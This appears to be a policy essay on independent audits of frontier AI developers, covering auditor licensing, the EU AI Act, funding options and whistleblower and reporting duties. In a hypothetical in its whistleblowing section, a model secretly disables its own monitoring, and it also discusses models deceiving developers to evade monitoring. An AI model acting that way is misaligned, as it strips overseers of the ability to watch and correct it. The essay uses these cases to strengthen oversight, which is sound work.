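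Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which leaked in October 2026, would let evaluators work without a licence. Its published *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The independence of such evaluators, including the embedded ones that Amodei wants the law to require, would depend largely on who decides whether they are qualified and who can remove them.

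If auditors must be licensed, a regulator can revoke the licence of one that hides findings. Without licensing, a developer can keep hiring an auditor that every competent observer distrusts. But licensing could keep new auditors out of a field that already has too few, and the licensing body needs to know what a good evaluation is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A regulator could start by licensing conduct, such as independence and security, and set looser rules for methods until the science improves.

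### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If every evaluator insisted on these conditions, a developer could not get easier terms by threatening to hire a different evaluator. But a single qualified evaluator outside the agreement would weaken it, and nobody can fine a developer for ignoring the standard.

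Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller set of rules alongside their four AI Assurance Levels, the highest of which should let auditors rule out significant deception. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard contracts designed to prevent auditor shopping. People moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Audit conclusions would expire automatically when their assumptions stopped being true, for example after a developer changed a model's safeguards.

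They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards. That would give AI auditing the outside inspection it now lacks, but the new body would need better protection than the PCAOB had against leaks to the firms it inspects and against political interference.

### The EU's rules for AI

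The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For these evaluations, unlike those in Illinois, the developer neither chooses nor hires the evaluator.

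Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may demand only the data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article exempts disclosures that EU trade-secret law permits, including those that reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

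Most outside testing will probably take place under the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with two main exceptions. They can skip this step if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find anyone suitable.

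The second exception is understandable while experts are scarce, but a developer could offer a low fee or harsh secrecy terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The Commission could prevent much of this by asking the developer for the terms it offered and its reasons for rejecting each applicant.

### Who could pay instead of the developer

Even Sarbanes-Oxley left companies paying for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues say alternatives urgently need exploring, and the Massachusetts amendment would let developers pay only while no other funding exists. There are four main alternatives.

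Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would both choose and pay the assessors, much as Gujarat's central pool did for pollution auditors. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues' estimates suggest that even $10 million would pay for several audits at the second assurance level every year, so the industry could easily afford this.

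Rival developers who pool money in a fund and agree on how to spend it may break competition law. Koivula and Tlaie suggest having an independent non-profit run the fund, which would help. But developers could still stop contributing if they disliked the results, and whoever ran the fund would be the obvious target for influence. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little of it.

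A compulsory levy prevents developers from withdrawing their funding. American listed companies must fund the PCAOB through a fee based on their market value, and nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of the NRC's costs. A plant can't use these fees to reward a friendly inspector, because it owes them whatever the inspector reports. However, a levy needs a law, and politicians who control the spending can underfund the inspectorate, as happened when the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget.

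Insurers could pay for audits, or give discounts to developers that pass them. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know about the developer's faults, which makes the insurer a better client for an auditor than the developer is. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance, and they think strong liability laws would have to come first. Insurers limit how much they pay. If a policy covers $500 million and a disaster causes $20 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 2.5% of the loss. It therefore has a strong reason to check for the risk of moderate accidents, but much less reason to pay for an audit of catastrophic risks.

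Governments could pay auditors from general taxation, which would make them independent of the industry's money but dependent on political decisions. Under the Massachusetts amendment, for example, the legislature must approve state funding each time. A government may also be a large customer of the developer, or want it to succeed as a national champion, and might then prefer not to hear about a serious fault. Government funding would make the most sense for tests that use classified information, because government staff would have to run many of them anyway.

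These sources could be combined, for example with a levy for routine audits and government money for classified tests.

### What an auditor who finds a danger may tell, and to whom

Suppose an auditor working inside a developer discovers that a new model has been secretly disabling its own monitoring. The auditor tells the managers, who decide to release the model next week anyway. The auditor has signed a secrecy agreement, and the contract allows a public report only in two months, after the developer has had a chance to redact it.

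The auditor can normally report its findings to the developer's senior managers and often to its board. That may be enough, since directors don't always know what their staff have decided. If it isn't, the auditor's position depends heavily on where it is and exactly what it found.

Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, and members of the public can report one too. But most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour. An auditor could therefore report such deception in ordinary use, but not when the auditor's own test provoked it. The bill's whistleblower rules define "covered employees" as those responsible for managing these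 risks, which seems to leave out an auditor employed by another organisation.

The Massachusetts amendment would forbid developers from discriminating against "any person" who makes a disclosure under the law. That wording might help an outside evaluator, but the amendment's ban on contracts that prevent disclosure covers only employees, so an evaluator could still be sued for breaking its secrecy agreement. The June draft in Congress went further and protected independent contractors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but only when they reported a violation of federal law. An analyst at METR might not qualify, because METR, not the analyst, is the contractor. Sarbanes-Oxley had a similar ambiguity until 2014, when the Supreme Court ruled that it also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

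An American auditor does have one general protection. Under a 2016 law, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An auditor could use this protection after seeing a developer break a safety framework that state law required it to follow. The protection would not apply if the danger involved no suspected violation, and the developer might also try to sue for breach of contract.

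European auditors are better protected, because the EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for contractors. It also overrides secrecy agreements when a whistleblower has reasonable grounds to think that disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a danger that managers knowingly ignored would often be a breach. Whistleblowers may go public if the authorities fail to act, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

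### Making the warning a duty

American accountants have had a duty to warn since 1995, when Congress added a procedure for illegal acts to securities law. It works roughly like this:

1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act tells the company's management and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
2. If the act seriously affects the accounts and management doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board.
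3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor proof.
4. If no proof arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns.

The company gets a chance to correct the problem before the auditor must report it to the SEC, and neither investors nor the company can sue the auditor over what that report contains. The auditor can also truthfully say that it had no choice. That matters to an AI auditor that needs the developer's goodwill, because a compulsory warning looks less like betrayal than a voluntary one.

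Accountants have rarely completed the procedure. The GAO counted only 29 such reports to the SEC between 1996 and May 2003, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Most companies may have fixed their problems after the first warning, but auditors may also have avoided conclusions that would oblige them to report. An AI auditor with the same duty could likewise decide that a worrying log was "unclear", so back-checks would have to cover that decision too.

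An AI version would need a different trigger, because an extremely dangerous model may not break any law. It could apply to any serious danger that the auditor reasonably believes the developer isn't controlling. It would also need shorter deadlines when a model is already running or close to release.

### Sending the full report to a regulator

A simpler design would send every unredacted report to a regulator. The auditor would not have to decide whether a danger was serious enough to justify a warning, and the regulator could check whether each redaction in the public version hid a secret or a finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

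Illinois did not adopt this design. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep a copy while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The developer must also describe and justify any redactions as far as secrecy permits. The attorney general might be able to demand the full report during an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. However, the engrossed bill exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some.

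Developers can fairly object to routine disclosure, because a state office holding every frontier developer's secrets would be an attractive target for spies. The regulator could instead read the full reports on the developer's premises, as chemical weapons inspectors do with the most sensitive papers. An independent custodian could keep an encrypted copy in case someone altered the original.

The regulator would also need staff who could understand the reports. If five developers came under the Massachusetts amendment, they would produce at least 15 evaluations and five compliance audits a year. An attorney general's office without AI specialists might file these without reading them. If a report contained an urgent warning, a fine after release could come too late. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

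Routine full reports and protected disclosure guard against different failures. The reports reach the regulator even when an auditor is too timid to raise the alarm, but they arrive on a schedule and contain only what the audit organisation chose to write. A protected right to disclose lets a single analyst warn the regulator immediately, including about a director who has softened the report. It also risks false alarms and leaks by people who call themselves whistleblowers.

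The law could reduce that risk by protecting the disclosure of only the information needed for the warning. An auditor can tell a regulator, or in an emergency the public, that a model disables its monitoring, without explaining how the developer trained it. The hardest cases are warnings that are dangerous in themselves, such as one that reveals a simple way to make a public model help with a biological weapon. In such cases, the auditor should be free to tell officials everything but should tell the public only that the danger exists.
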